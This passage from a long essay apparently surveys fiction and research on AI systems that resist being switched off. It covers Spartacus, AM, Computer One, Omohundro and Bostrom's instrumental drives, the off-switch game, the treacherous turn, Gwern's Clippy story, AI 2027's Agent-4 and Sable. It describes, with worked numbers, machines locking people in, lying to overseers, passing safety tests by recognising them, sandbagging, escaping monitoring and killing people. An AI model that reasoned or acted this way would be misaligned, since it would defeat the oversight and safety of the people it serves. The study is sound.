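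The test starts when somebody cuts the power to one node. A naval lieutenant objects that this will prove nothing, because any decent network treats a dead node as a fault and moves its work elsewhere. Krantz agrees, but says that a system programmed to survive should also conclude that if something outside its control can shut down one node, the same thing could shut down the others.

Suppose Spartacus has ten nodes, and each breaks down by accident one day in a thousand, independently of the rest. After one node has failed, the chance that the other nine will all fail on the same day is one in a billion billion billion, which Spartacus can safely ignore. But if whatever shut down the first node can also reach the other nine, the spares give Spartacus very little protection.

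Krantz expects Spartacus to respond by rearranging its internal connections to send power around the break. Dyer thinks it will easily succeed, since it can monitor every point in the network and try combinations billions of times faster than people can. Even so, it could succeed without knowing that anything exists outside the network, detecting the trouble only as a pattern of broken connections.

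The people will then cut the power at a substation that only a human hand can operate. Spartacus cannot get round this by rearranging the network. It can restore the node only by sending a drone to build a physical bypass, and to do that it must realise that the cause lies at a particular physical location outside itself. Krantz calls this realisation a gigantic leap. The people will tear out the bypass and any replacement Spartacus builds. If nothing more happens, Krantz will be satisfied, because a few thousand people can take a system apart faster than its drones can repair it.

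He lowers his voice for the next possibility. Spartacus knows that its own drones have to reach a substation to repair it, so it might conclude that whatever keeps breaking the substation has to get there too. It could then block the way in instead of waiting for damage, and the people would have to force their way through with specially built destroyer drones or other weapons.

Blocking the way in would mean that Spartacus expected something to enter, but perhaps not that it knew people had plans. It would not need to know this if it sealed the door against anything that moved and never changed its methods. A decoy would be better evidence that it knew. If Spartacus left one substation lightly guarded to draw people away from another, it would be relying on them to notice the weak point and try to exploit it.

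A colonel asks what happens if Spartacus attacks. Krantz says their weapons would be adequate and adds, with some irritation, that Spartacus is very unlikely to come to think of people as an adversary.

A LibraryThing reviewer of Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* points out that a computer in the story can be dangerous without being aware of people. It only has to discover by experiment that some action helps it reach its goal. Suppose Spartacus found that its nodes failed less often after it let the air out of the corridors leading to them. It could kill everyone in those corridors while knowing only that fewer nodes were failing, and Krantz's reassurance about adversaries would not protect them.

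### The war on Janus

Krantz and Linsay also set a limit that determines who wins. If Spartacus defeats every other measure, the people will cut off its solar power and rely on a separate fusion plant for life support. Engineers could build similar safeguards into TITAN on Earth, so stopping Spartacus by any of these methods counts as a victory.

Past that point they have lost and only want to survive. Ships waiting outside will fire missiles at the station's solar receivers, and will do so automatically if they lose contact with Janus. If that fails as well, everyone evacuates through the hub or, if Spartacus has cut them off from it, through the rim. Krantz tells the officers that they have prepared for everything. Dyer thinks of saying that nothing can go wrong, but remembers how many sick jokes use the phrase and keeps quiet.

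Life on Janus is very comfortable while Spartacus runs it undisturbed. Then the people begin to interfere. According to Daily Kos, Spartacus doesn't understand the interruptions at first, but gradually becomes aware that there are actors outside itself. They keep blocking it from doing its job, each side responds to what the other has just done, and people start to die. Hogan deliberately made Spartacus perceive the world in a very alien way, through sensors all over the station, so it encounters people as a cause of trouble long before it has any reason to think they are like itself.

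The people are also slow to understand what is happening. They had planned for a machine that might block a few doors, but they end up fighting a war. Linsay rejects Dyer's advice on how to defend against Spartacus, and Dyer turns out to be right. Linsay's final assault saves lives but fails to shut the computer down. By the end, the people are prepared to set off a nuclear explosion aboard Janus. They have lost by their own rules, because they could hardly use that method on a computer network covering the Earth.

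The explosion doesn't happen, because Spartacus comes to see the people as fellow intelligences. The fighting ends, with the prospect that people and such machines will work together. Hogan prepares for this in the laboratory scenes, where Hector protects his simulated dog.

The earlier stages of the test have also prepared for it in a less obvious way. Krantz imagines Spartacus reasoning from its own case to work out that its enemies need access to a substation. Its drones need a way in, so the other side probably does as well. Spartacus might then reason that it wants to survive, so perhaps they do too. Comparing others with itself would first help it fight people and later give it a reason to stop.

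### Whether the experiment proves anything

In a review of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, TC (1999) complains that the novel becomes a war story so quickly that it leaves its original question unanswered. In TC's account of the premise, an intelligent machine will probably become self-aware, self-awareness will probably bring a survival instinct, and that instinct could easily lead the machine to remove threats such as people. Dyer's team builds the survival instinct into Spartacus, so its behavior can't show that a machine without such an instinct would acquire one, although machines in other novels do.

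But the team is mainly asking whether people could still stop a machine that wanted to survive, and installing that drive makes sense for such a test. A car manufacturer drives a car into a wall to find out whether the seat belts work, and the test doesn't imply that cars tend to drive into walls. If people can reliably switch off a machine designed to resist, they have some reason to feel confident that they could switch off one that may never try to resist.

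A victory on Janus might have given people on Earth too much confidence, because Janus is probably easier to control than the Earth. The people on Janus are mostly trained soldiers who know trouble is coming because they plan to cause it. They have spent months preparing, and they have an independent power plant to keep them alive. TITAN's users on Earth would be relying on it for food and transport when they first noticed something wrong, and many would probably oppose switching it off.

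The defeat is also hard to interpret. Krantz says that if Spartacus wins, there can be no question of taking a similar risk with TITAN. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't follow that TITAN would behave like Spartacus. During the tests, people really were trying to shut Spartacus down, and it learned this. The publisher's summary of the manga version, Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, puts "attacked" in quotation marks when it describes the tests, but from Spartacus's side they are real attacks. A LibraryThing reviewer says that the fatal flaw in the plan was that nobody told Spartacus it was an experiment. Telling it would have been difficult, though, because at the start Spartacus didn't know that anyone else existed.

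Dyer's team could reply that any large system will eventually meet interference, because parts fail, technicians disconnect things for repair, and frightened people pull plugs. The attacks on Janus compress years of such events into a short time. This is a fair reason to test how Spartacus copes with interruptions, but a weaker reason for the later stages, in which people repeatedly tear out repairs and force their way past its defences. A machine that had met only ordinary breakdowns and maintenance would have had much less evidence that anyone was against it.

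The test was meant to find out whether people could stop Spartacus, and they couldn't. The story ends happily because Spartacus stopped itself. According to the Daily Kos summary, the story treats this outcome as nearly impossible, so it would be rash to expect the same from a second Spartacus.

### When the machine recognises minds

Spartacus becomes less dangerous when it understands that people have minds. HAL understands this from the beginning, which helps him deceive Bowman. P-1 kills Burke because it has studied his personality. Colossus can use threats because it knows that people can be frightened.

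Part of the reason may be that the war on Janus grows out of a misunderstanding. Spartacus doesn't object to people until they interfere with it, and it doesn't understand why they do. HAL has much less to misunderstand, because he knows that his crew are considering disconnecting him. Knowing more about their minds mostly helps him predict when they are likely to do it.

But misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, because the people on Janus really are trying to shut Spartacus down. After discovering that its attackers have minds, Spartacus could just as easily have learned to set better traps for them. For Hogan's ending to work, Spartacus must also care about those minds, as Hector apparently cares about the dog, or at least decide that it would be safer at peace with them.

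People have to take a similar risk. They can save Janus only if a career soldier with a nuclear weapon accepts a scientific theory about why Spartacus has stopped fighting. But Spartacus would also have had good reason to stop if it had learned about the bomb and wanted to live. HAL apologised and handed over the hibernation controls shortly before he opened the airlocks.

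## Fear, hatred or means to an end: the motives authors give

Spartacus fights its operators because its designers gave it a drive to survive. An author who leaves out such a drive needs another reason for a machine to act against its operators. The usual ones are hatred, fear and *instrumental reason*, a reason to do something only because it helps achieve something else.

Operators could tell these motives apart by making the machine two offers. The first is a promise never to switch it off, with proof that they mean it. A machine that is frightened, or that only wants to keep running until it finishes its work, would then have no need to attack them, but one that hates them would go on hurting them. The second is to switch it off but have another machine finish the work just as well. A machine that cares only about its work could accept this, while a frightened one would still resist.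 Mission Control more or less made HAL the second offer when it proposed to run his ship from Earth, and his fear of disconnection seems to have outweighed it.

### Ellison's AM

In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), America, Russia and China each build an enormous computer to manage the Third World War. The computers become conscious and merge into a single mind called AM, which kills everyone on Earth except four men and a woman. AM has kept the five alive inside itself for 109 years to torture them. It has turned one of them, Benny, from a brilliant scientist into something half ape.

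If AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", were worried about its own safety, it would have killed the five survivors too. They are the only people left who could harm it, yet it works to keep them alive. Killing everyone else did make AM safer, since some of those people might have found a way to shut it down, but Ellison doesn't suggest that this was its motive.

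Ower says AM wants revenge on humanity for creating it. Ted, the narrator, explains that people gave AM the ability to think but almost no way to use that ability, since AM can't go anywhere or belong anywhere. AM tells him that engraving the word "hate" on every tiny part of its nearly 400 million miles of printed circuits would not express a billionth of what it feels.

Hatred of this kind requires a fairly complex mind. AM has to remember an injury, blame somebody for it and want that person to suffer, even if the suffering achieves nothing else. It also has to spread the blame widely, since nothing in the story suggests these five people built it. But it could do all this without predicting what they might do next.

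AM loses four of its victims because it fails to predict what they will do. In an ice cavern, Benny is so hungry that he begins to eat the face of another captive, Gorrister. Ted realises that death would end their torment and that AM can't bring anyone back to life. He and Ellen, the only woman, kill the other three, and he kills her in the few seconds before AM recovers from the shock. AM then turns him into a jelly-like creature that has no mouth and cannot injure itself.

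Ower attributes the transformation to AM's anger, but AM has also chosen the new body with some care. Killing himself was the only way Ted could still frustrate AM, and the new body prevents it. AM has neutralised him as other machines neutralise people who try to switch them off, except that AM needs him alive.

### The warning in *Computer One*

Warwick Collins's novel *Computer One* came out in 1993. Taylor (1998), in *The ghost in the machine*, reports that Collins wrote it in 1991 and that no major firm would publish it. In the novel, a network called Computer One runs the world's industry and transport and maintains itself, so people's main problem is how to fill their leisure. Enzo Yakuda, a professor who studies ants, bees and wasps, lectures at a conference on this problem. He tells the audience that the network has decided to exterminate them, and they react badly.

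According to Kirkus Reviews' *Computer One*, the lecture connects Darwin and Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist who wrote about animal aggression, with a sudden rise in atmospheric radioactivity. Yakuda counts Computer One as a species because it can reproduce itself. Publishers Weekly's *Computer One* (1997) summarises his theory as predicting that Computer One will compete with people for their ecological niche, the place in nature that a species lives in and lives off.

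Competition of this sort doesn't require a motive. Grey squirrels have replaced red ones in most of England without regarding them as a threat. The theory might explain why people would lose to Computer One, but not why the network would pay special attention to people who could interfere with it.

Yakuda's other argument does give the network a motive. Audible's *Computer One* describes him as believing that the network's self-repair function will make a confrontation with humanity inevitable. Collins also made a similar argument outside the novel. His 1994 article for The Spectator became the novel's preface, and Prospect's *Lock up your laptops*, an essay that is evidently also his, explains the reasoning in more detail.

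The argument starts with engineers who instruct a computer system to repair itself. The system mends failed parts and scans for parts that may fail later. The scan also covers people, because they work at the edges of the system and can still intervene in it. The system will then guard against people as it guards against any other possible fault. It will act as if it were defending itself, even though nobody has given it a wish to live, and its behaviour will be "similar to paranoia".

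This motive assumes much less about the machine's mind than Ellison's does. The machine needs no feelings, so "fear" is only a convenient word for what it does. The essay suggests that a machine without human consciousness might be more dangerous, because it could decide to eliminate people with no conscience to restrain it. But the machine does have to anticipate threats long before they appear. HAL knew his operators had discussed disconnecting him, whereas Computer One moves against people who are happy with it.

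The argument also has a gap, because a system that scans its surroundings for possible faults should notice that people mend what it can't. That gives it good reason to look after its repairmen, much as Butler expected machines to do. Collins's argument works only if the machines no longer need repairmen. The Prospect essay predicts that within forty years computers will control the factories that make other computers and be able to supply their own energy. People could then still get in the machines' way but would no longer be useful to them.

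Cahn (1994) wrote to The Spectator that people have fingers and can switch computers off, and that computers may design microcircuits but cannot make them. Collins (1994), in *Digit dig*, replied that no single finger could turn off a network that controls power stations and hospitals. The Prospect essay goes further and invites the reader to try switching off the internet. Somebody has to design and install a switch before anybody can use it, and people will install one only if they already agree that they are in danger. They would also have to agree on who may press it.

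That is a good answer about the switch, but Collins's letter does not mention the microcircuits. Cahn may have had the stronger argument there, because a machine that can't make its own parts would be foolish to kill the people who make them.

Yakuda worries that raising the alarm will bring about the disaster. If Computer One acts on its forecast of what people will do, a public lecture about the danger it poses makes that forecast worse. Soon after the lecture, the mirrors of a solar power station focus sunlight on Yakuda and his colleague Jameson while they are out walking. Jameson burns to death and Yakuda barely survives. But the radioactivity was already rising before the lecture, so Yakuda can't have started the extermination and may only have made himself an earlier target.

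Brikman (2024), in *'Computer One' by Warwick Collins*, likes the idea that we can't easily tell an intelligent being's aggression from preemptive self-defense. Schelling had described a similar case between people, in which a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

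In *Computer One*, though, most people have no weapon to use against the network and no idea that they are in a conflict with it. It could presumably have watched them for years before it needed to do anything. According to the Kirkus review, which AbeBooks prints in full, the network also exterminates animal and plant life, which could never have switched it off. Perhaps it found killing everything easier than killing only people, or perhaps Yakuda's theory about rival species was right.

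### Survival as a means

The Spectator also printed *Switching off*, a letter from Partridge (1994), a professor of computer science at Exeter. He wrote that after twenty-five years in artificial intelligence he had finally recognised vacuum cleaners as the real menace. They were "motivated solely to clean", and the National Grid connected them all. He warned of a national consciousness that wanted to rid the world of dust and crumbs.

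Partridge was joking, but others later used very similar examples seriously. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, began *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by asking what harm a chess-playing robot could do. He argued that unless it was designed with special care, it would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it's off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that a machine that places no value on its own survival might still protect itself, because surviving helps with almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, likes to say that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

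Collins's network protects itself because its engineers told it to keep itself in repair. Omohundro's robot needs only a goal to protect itself, even one as harmless as playing chess. Susan Calvin had reached a similar conclusion about Asimov's Machines, which protect themselves because humanity depends on them. Asimov's laws, however, gave the Machines an unusually grand goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, has an aphorism that rules out hatred as the motive. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Book Review*, quotes its opening, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". Yudkowsky's point is that a machine might want the atoms in your body for something else. That would be a reason to kill people who could never have interfered with it. The argument about switches concerns people who can, and it runs as follows:

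1. The machine has a goal, and it will achieve less of that goal if it stops running.
2. It knows that certain people may stop it.
3. It can make this less likely at a small cost to the goal.
4. So it has a reason to act against those people, unless something else in its goals counts against doing so.

Suppose a computer at a mountain observatory has the goal of finishing a catalogue of the stars. It values a finished catalogue at 100 and an unfinished one at 0. Three astronomers live at the observatory and may shut the computer down to save electricity. The computer controls the lock on their dormitory. Locking them in would remove the danger, but the computer would have to miss some nights of observation to keep watch on them, a loss it values at 5.

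If the chance of a shutdown is 0.3, leaving the astronomers alone is worth 0.7 × 100, or 70. Locking them in is worth 100 − 5, or 95, so the computer does better by locking the door. If the chance is only 0.02, leaving them alone is worth 98, so the computer does better by continuing its catalogue. If its designers have made it care about the astronomers, so that harming them subtracts a further 40, locking them in is worth only 55, and the computer does better by leaving them alone even when the chance of a shutdown is 0.3.

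| Chance of a shutdown | Leave the astronomers alone | Lock them in | Lock them in, if harming them costs a further 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 95 | 55 |
| 0.02 | 98 | 95 | 55 |

A computer that cares this much about the astronomers leaves them alone in both cases, but one that doesn't care will lock the door whenever the chance of a shutdown is above 0.05, where the expected loss from a shutdown equals what it would lose by locking the door.

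An author who wants this computer to attack therefore has to make the threat large, the attack easy or the computer indifferent to people, and usually needs some of each. The threat to HAL is large because Mission Control has ordered the crew to disconnect him. Heinlein's lunar computer faces little threat, since the only operator who knows that it is conscious is its friend. Writers can make the attack easy by giving the machine an ordinary reason to control something deadly, such as the airlocks or a field of solar mirrors. The computer also has to account for the risk of failure. If the astronomers had a one in four chance of breaking out and would then certainly shut the computer down, locking them in would be worth 75 − 5, or 70, which is no better than leaving them alone even at the higher chance of a shutdown.

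The arithmetic also shows how Yakuda could be right that a confrontation is inevitable, even though hardly anyone in his world wants to switch off Computer One. If the observatory's computer faced the 0.02 risk every year and its catalogue took twenty years, it would have only about a two in three chance of finishing, and leaving the astronomers alone would be worth about 67. A machine told to keep itself in repair never finishes its work, so even a tiny yearly risk eventually adds up to enough to justify an attack, unless the machine cares about people or the risk fades.

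### Whether intelligence brings a will to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that such stories confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which is different from wanting something. People often have both intelligence and an appetite for power because natural selection, which is competitive, produced both. Engineers design computers, so he sees no reason to expect that a clever one will want to conquer anybody.

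Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern machine learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Animals that didn't struggle to survive left no descendants, they argued, but nobody has bred computers this way, so computers have no survival instinct to make them dominate others.

This is a strong objection to AM. Ellison never explains how three military computers came to feel humiliated by their own existence, and AM's fury looks very much like a clever prisoner's. It is also a fair objection to Yakuda's use of Lorenz, since we can infer little about what a network will do from how animals fight their rivals.

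The objection is much weaker against the instrumental argument, which does not depend on the machine wanting power or fearing death. Bostrom even starts from the same premise as Pinker, that a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal. The observatory computer's goal is a catalogue, not power over astronomers, and it locks the door because that option scores 95 and the alternative scores 70.

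Russell gave LeCun much the same reply in an online debate that followed the article. He described a simple mathematical model in which a robot gets its only reward from fetching coffee, a person may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button. LeCun answered that nobody sensible would build a powerful machine with such a bare objective. He said designers would add terms to the objective to stop the machine from hurting people, and would add more if it still behaved badly.

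LeCun's safeguard is the further 40 in the example, and it works in both cases in the table. But it has to be large enough for every situation the computer may meet. If there is an even chance that the astronomers will shut the computer down, leaving them alone is worth 50 and locking them in is worth 55, so it locks the door despite the safeguard. Designers could choose a number much bigger than 40, but they would still have to define harm, which is where Macintyre went wrong with the watchbirds.

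Adding more terms later is also difficult, because a computer whose only goal is its catalogue will predict that a new term would make it spend time on other things, and so has a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro and Bostrom expect machines to protect their goals for this reason. LeCun might reply that the engineers would make their corrections during testing, while the machine was still too weak to resist much, and for many faults this would probably be enough.

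### The off-switch game

So far the computer has known exactly what it was trying to achieve. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, analyses a robot whose goal is to give a person whatever she wants, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide whether to switch it off.

The observatory can serve as an example again. The computer now wants to do what is best for the astronomers, who know things about the station that it doesn't. It thinks there is a 0.7 chance that continuing the catalogue would be worth 60 to them and a 0.3 chance that it would do them harm worth −40, perhaps because they need the electricity for heating. If it disables its off switch and continues regardless, it can expect

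0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (−40) = 30.

If the computer switches itself off, the result is worth 0. If it leaves the switch alone, the astronomers will let it continue when the catalogue is good for them and stop it when it isn't, which is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 0, or 42. It does better by leaving them free to stop it, because they will do so only when it is about to make a mistake. Its own goal gives it a reason to let them use the switch, so nobody had to add a rule against resisting.

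This reason disappears if the computer is certain that it is right. Suppose it is sure that continuing is worth 60. Asking the astronomers gains it nothing if they agree, and if they disagree, it thinks they are making a mistake. HAL is in this position when he insists that he is incapable of error. From his point of view, the crew's freedom to disconnect him can only lead to mistakes, because he has none for them to prevent.

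The computer also has to trust the astronomers' judgement. If they make the wrong decision one time in five, leaving them the switch is worth 31.2, slightly more than the 30 it can get by continuing regardless. If they are wrong one time in four, leaving them the switch is worth only 28.5, so the computer should ignore them. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues showed how the value of the switch falls as the person becomes less reliable. This would be a serious problem for most of the machines in these novels, because their operators often lie to them and quarrel with each other.

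In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey pointed out another weakness. The computer can only consider the possibilities its designers have given it. If they have left out the astronomers' need for heating, it may study the astronomers for years and become confident that they want the catalogue above everything else. When one of them reaches for the switch because he is cold, the computer will conclude that he has made a mistake.

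A defender of the off-switch game could answer that designers should leave the machine some doubt about whether they have thought of everything. The difficulty is giving it enough doubt to accept correction, but not so much that it never gets anything done. Collins's network has no such doubt and never considers whether the engineers who told it to repair itself wanted it to outlast them.

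## Machines that hide their intentions until it is too late

The computer at the mountain observatory has a better option than locking up its astronomers, who may shut it down to save electricity. It could tell them, falsely, that it uses hardly any. If they believe it and the chance of a shutdown falls from 0.3 to 0.01, leaving them alone is worth 99, compared with 95 for locking them in. The computer loses no nights of observation to guarding a door, and the astronomers don't know it has deceived them.

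A machine that hides its intentions goes further than one that strikes before people can stop it, because it shapes what they believe so that they never try. HAL deceives his crew only briefly, and P-1 hides its existence. Other fictional machines work in full view of their operators and hide only their goals.

### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines how such a machine might deceive its makers. AI systems come to run trains, cars and military drones. They cause accidents, engineers respond by making them smarter, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude from the statistics that smarter AI is safer AI. A group of researchers then builds a far more general AI and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting the outside world. The smarter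 they make it, the better it behaves, so they release it, and it destroys them.

In what Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough and rearranges the world to suit its goals. An AI that wants something its makers would not allow has an instrumental reason to stop them from interfering. While they are stronger, its best protection is to behave as an AI with good aims would, because then they will keep it running and give it more to do. It can stop pretending once they can no longer stop it.

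The name refers to the attack, but ever since the machine began behaving well for show, it has been choosing its actions by how its operators are likely to respond. If HAL changed when Simonson's voice faded, then by the same standard this machine may have changed years before it strikes, and its operators probably saw only a good test result.

An AI that hides its intentions can ruin the evidence its operators would most like to have. Suppose one AI in ten is hostile, friendly AIs always pass a safety test, and hostile AIs that don't know about the test pass one time in five. An AI that passes then has only about a 2 per cent chance of being hostile. But if hostile AIs recognise the test and always pass, an AI that passes still has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, the same as before the test.

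The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) objected that, on this reasoning, no amount of testing could ever show that an AI is safe, and for all we know a dangerous one already exists and is hiding its intentions. The blogger expected Bostrom to say that a long record of good behaviour should at least lower our suspicions, but could not find that claim in the chapter.

Testing is more useful if the AI sometimes fails to recognise a test. A hostile AI that misses one test in ten will still pass 92 per cent of them, so a single pass is almost no evidence that an AI is safe. But it will pass fifty in a row less than 2 per cent of the time, and an AI that does so has only about a one in 600 chance of being hostile. The fifty tests have to be different enough that recognising one doesn't help with the next. If an AI has learned to spot them all, it will pass them all and its operators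 will learn nothing.

Bostrom adds two awkward cases. An AI might not care about its own survival if it expects its makers to build a successor with the same goal. It could then break down on purpose, in some reassuring way, so that they trust the successor more. Or an AI might not deceive anyone at first. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it does this by being useful until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Even a perfect test could not find that plan before the AI had thought of it.

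### Hired criminals and faulty robots

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), the AI Wintermute has to hide from the Turing police, who are named after Alan Turing and exist to stop AIs from making themselves more intelligent. One character compares their power to a shotgun wired to every AI's forehead. Wintermute belongs to the rich Tessier-Ashpool family. It wants to merge with the family's other AI, Neuromancer, and become something much greater than either, a wish that a member of the family built into it.

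Wintermute therefore works through hired people. Case, a burnt-out hacker, takes his orders from a former soldier called Armitage, who has had surgeons plant sacs of poison in Case's blood vessels to make sure he finishes the job. Wintermute built Armitage's personality in the mind of a ruined colonel. Anybody watching the gang would see thieves working for a soldier, and even Case and his partner Molly have to investigate Armitage to discover the AI behind him.

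Wintermute hires people partly for secrecy and partly because, to free itself, it needs somebody to speak a password that its design prevents it from knowing. It would need that help even if there were no police. But if it expected nobody to interfere, it would hardly need Armitage, because it could have hired Case in its own name.

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the Turing agents who police AIs find out that Case is working for the AI Wintermute and arrest him in an orbital resort before the job is finished. Wintermute kills them with the resort's own machines, then merges with another AI, as it wanted. The merged AI later talks to Case and shows no interest in conquering anybody, so the catastrophe the police were guarding against doesn't happen, at least as far as Case can see.

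Archos, the AI in Daniel H. Wilson's *Robopocalypse* (2011), wants to take over. Its creator, Professor Nicholas Wasserman, talks to it in a sealed laboratory, where it tells him that he has made humans obsolete by creating it. When he tries to destroy it, it removes the oxygen from the room. Archos can be frank with Wasserman because he will not live to repeat what it says. His death also removes the person best placed to warn everyone else.

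Over the following months, robots begin to attack people. One kills a worker in a frozen yogurt shop, and another nearly strangles an old man in a Tokyo factory. Archos causes these attacks in order to measure how people react, but the attacks look like malfunctions. Faulty machines do kill people, as the Akashi robot arm did, so nobody has much reason to suspect a plan.

Archos's tests of how people react also alarm them. When Congresswoman Laura Perez proposes a law to defend people against robots, Archos has a doll attack her ten-year-old daughter. The girl is barely hurt, and Perez becomes more certain that the law is necessary. If Archos cared only about surprise, it would have left the dolls alone. The attack doesn't ruin its plan, however, and at what the survivors call Zero Hour, driverless cars hunt down pedestrians, planes crash into streets and lifts drop their passengers. After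 that, nobody mistakes the attacks for malfunctions. The rest of the novel is an open war, which people win with the help of robots that have broken free of Archos.

### A researcher asleep

Fiction by people who study AI risk tends to keep the machine hidden for longer. Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) opens when a researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a routine experiment because a reviewer wants more data, then goes out to the bars. At three in the morning, with nobody watching, the experiment's AI happens to form an idea of itself as an agent in a world.

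The AI's training text includes an old web page about the treacherous turn, which describes an evil AI named Clippy that wants to make paperclips. (Clippy was also the nickname of the cartoon paperclip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office.) The AI notices that Clippy's situation matches its own and estimates a 0.001 per cent chance that it is Clippy. In the story it imagines, Clippy takes over the world and sets its own reward as high as it likes, so even a tiny chance seems worth acting on. The AI starts to behave a little like Clippy, takes this as evidence that it is Clippy, and grows more confident. Researchers have since begun to test whether real language models pick up behaviour from stories in this way.

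The AI hides its escape from the researcher and then its spread from nearly everybody, because people could still destroy it and cut off its reward. At first nobody is looking, so it hardly needs to hide, but it doesn't know this. Once it has copied itself to an outside computer, it has to guess whether anyone has noticed. If someone has, lying low will be fatal, because there is only one copy. Otherwise, waiting for years would be safer than rushing.

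Suppose that patience succeeds nine times in ten if nobody has noticed and never if somebody has, while rushing succeeds six times in ten either way. If *q* is the chance that somebody has noticed, the AI should be patient when

0.9 × (1 − *q*) > 0.6,

which means whenever *q* is less than one in three. The AI feels sure that nobody has noticed, but decides to rush because it isn't completely sure and the rewards are enormous. That is a poor reason, since the size of the reward multiplies both sides and makes no difference to the choice. Rushing would make sense if it were nearly as safe as waiting, or if delay itself cost a great deal. Branwen's narrator calls the decision a mistake, though an understandable one.

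Branwen returns repeatedly to the researcher in bracketed passages. He wakes in the night worrying about typing errors, loses money when the AI drains a cryptocurrency, and wastes a day on people online who infuriate him, some of whom are probably the AI. The story never shows him connecting any of this with his experiment.

A government laboratory does better, because its own enormous AI, which people check at every step, works out what is happening and tells its overseers to push the big red button. They aren't authorised to push it, and before they bother anyone who is, they rerun the analysis in case it was a false alarm. The attack arrives during the second run. The overseers are careful and their procedure is sensible, but every check gives the enemy more time.

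Branwen's story is meant to help readers imagine a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in an AI's power, based only on kinds of machine learning that researchers knew about in 2022.

### Agent-4 and the committee

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a slower deception in *AI 2027*. They intended the scenario as a forecast and prepared it using about twenty-five tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. It also works as fiction, partly because the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style.

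OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its AIs to build better AIs, with a Chinese rival close behind. It trains them to follow a written set of principles called the Spec. As training goes on, the company catches one of them, Agent-3, in fewer lies, which could mean that Agent-3 is becoming more honest or better at lying. Its successor, Agent-4, deliberately deceives the company.

In the scenario, the problem comes from the training. OpenBrain can reward honesty only where it can check the answers. Elsewhere, a claim that merely looks honest scores just as well, and most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. Agent-4 comes to care about success and research, and treats the Spec the way a company boss treats tiresome regulations. It hides this because OpenBrain would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. Unlike HAL, a single copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind being switched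 off, which happens all the time, but the collective of 300,000 copies wants to continue.

Agent-4 does not try to escape, since OpenBrain is about to let it design Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to itself. It also hides what it has discovered about how AI systems work internally, because people could use those discoveries to correct it.

Then Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does some safety research better when somebody adds random noise to its workings, as if it had been trying to do the work badly. Monitoring of its internal activity suggests that it often thinks about deception. None of this is proof, and the rival company is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and *AI 2027* has a different ending for each decision.

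In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. By 2028 the people who predicted disaster are mocked. By 2029 there are cures for most diseases, and every week without treachery makes people more trusting, as falling accident rates do in Bostrom's story. The final AI, Consensus-1, waits an unusually long time because waiting improves its chances. In 2030, when people can no longer stop it, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

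In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the vote goes the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, and investigators ask isolated copies the same questions. The copies all begin with the same excuse, that their research is too complicated for humans. Under further questioning they contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), published on the *AI 2027* team's blog, explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted instead.

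### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their nonfiction book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Scott Alexander describes it on his blog Astral Codex Ten as "a specific sci-fi story" that they offer only as an example. According to SuperSummary, the story begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable.

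Sable hides from Galvanic that it has aims of its own, and later hides its escape from the rest of the world. It secretly causes a plague and then helps treat the victims, so people come to depend on it more. People also come to depend on Butler's machines, though those machines don't plan it.

Nobody at Galvanic chose Sable's aims. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the story is meant to show how AI is liable to end up with weird and unintended preferences. Galvanic is also fairly careful. It uses other AIs as supervisors and sets *honeypots*, staged opportunities to misbehave that are meant to catch a dishonest machine. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that if the company had taken no precautions, readers might have thought Sable won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies.

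The authors also slowed the story down so that readers could follow it. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped straight to superintelligence, which the authors consider entirely plausible.

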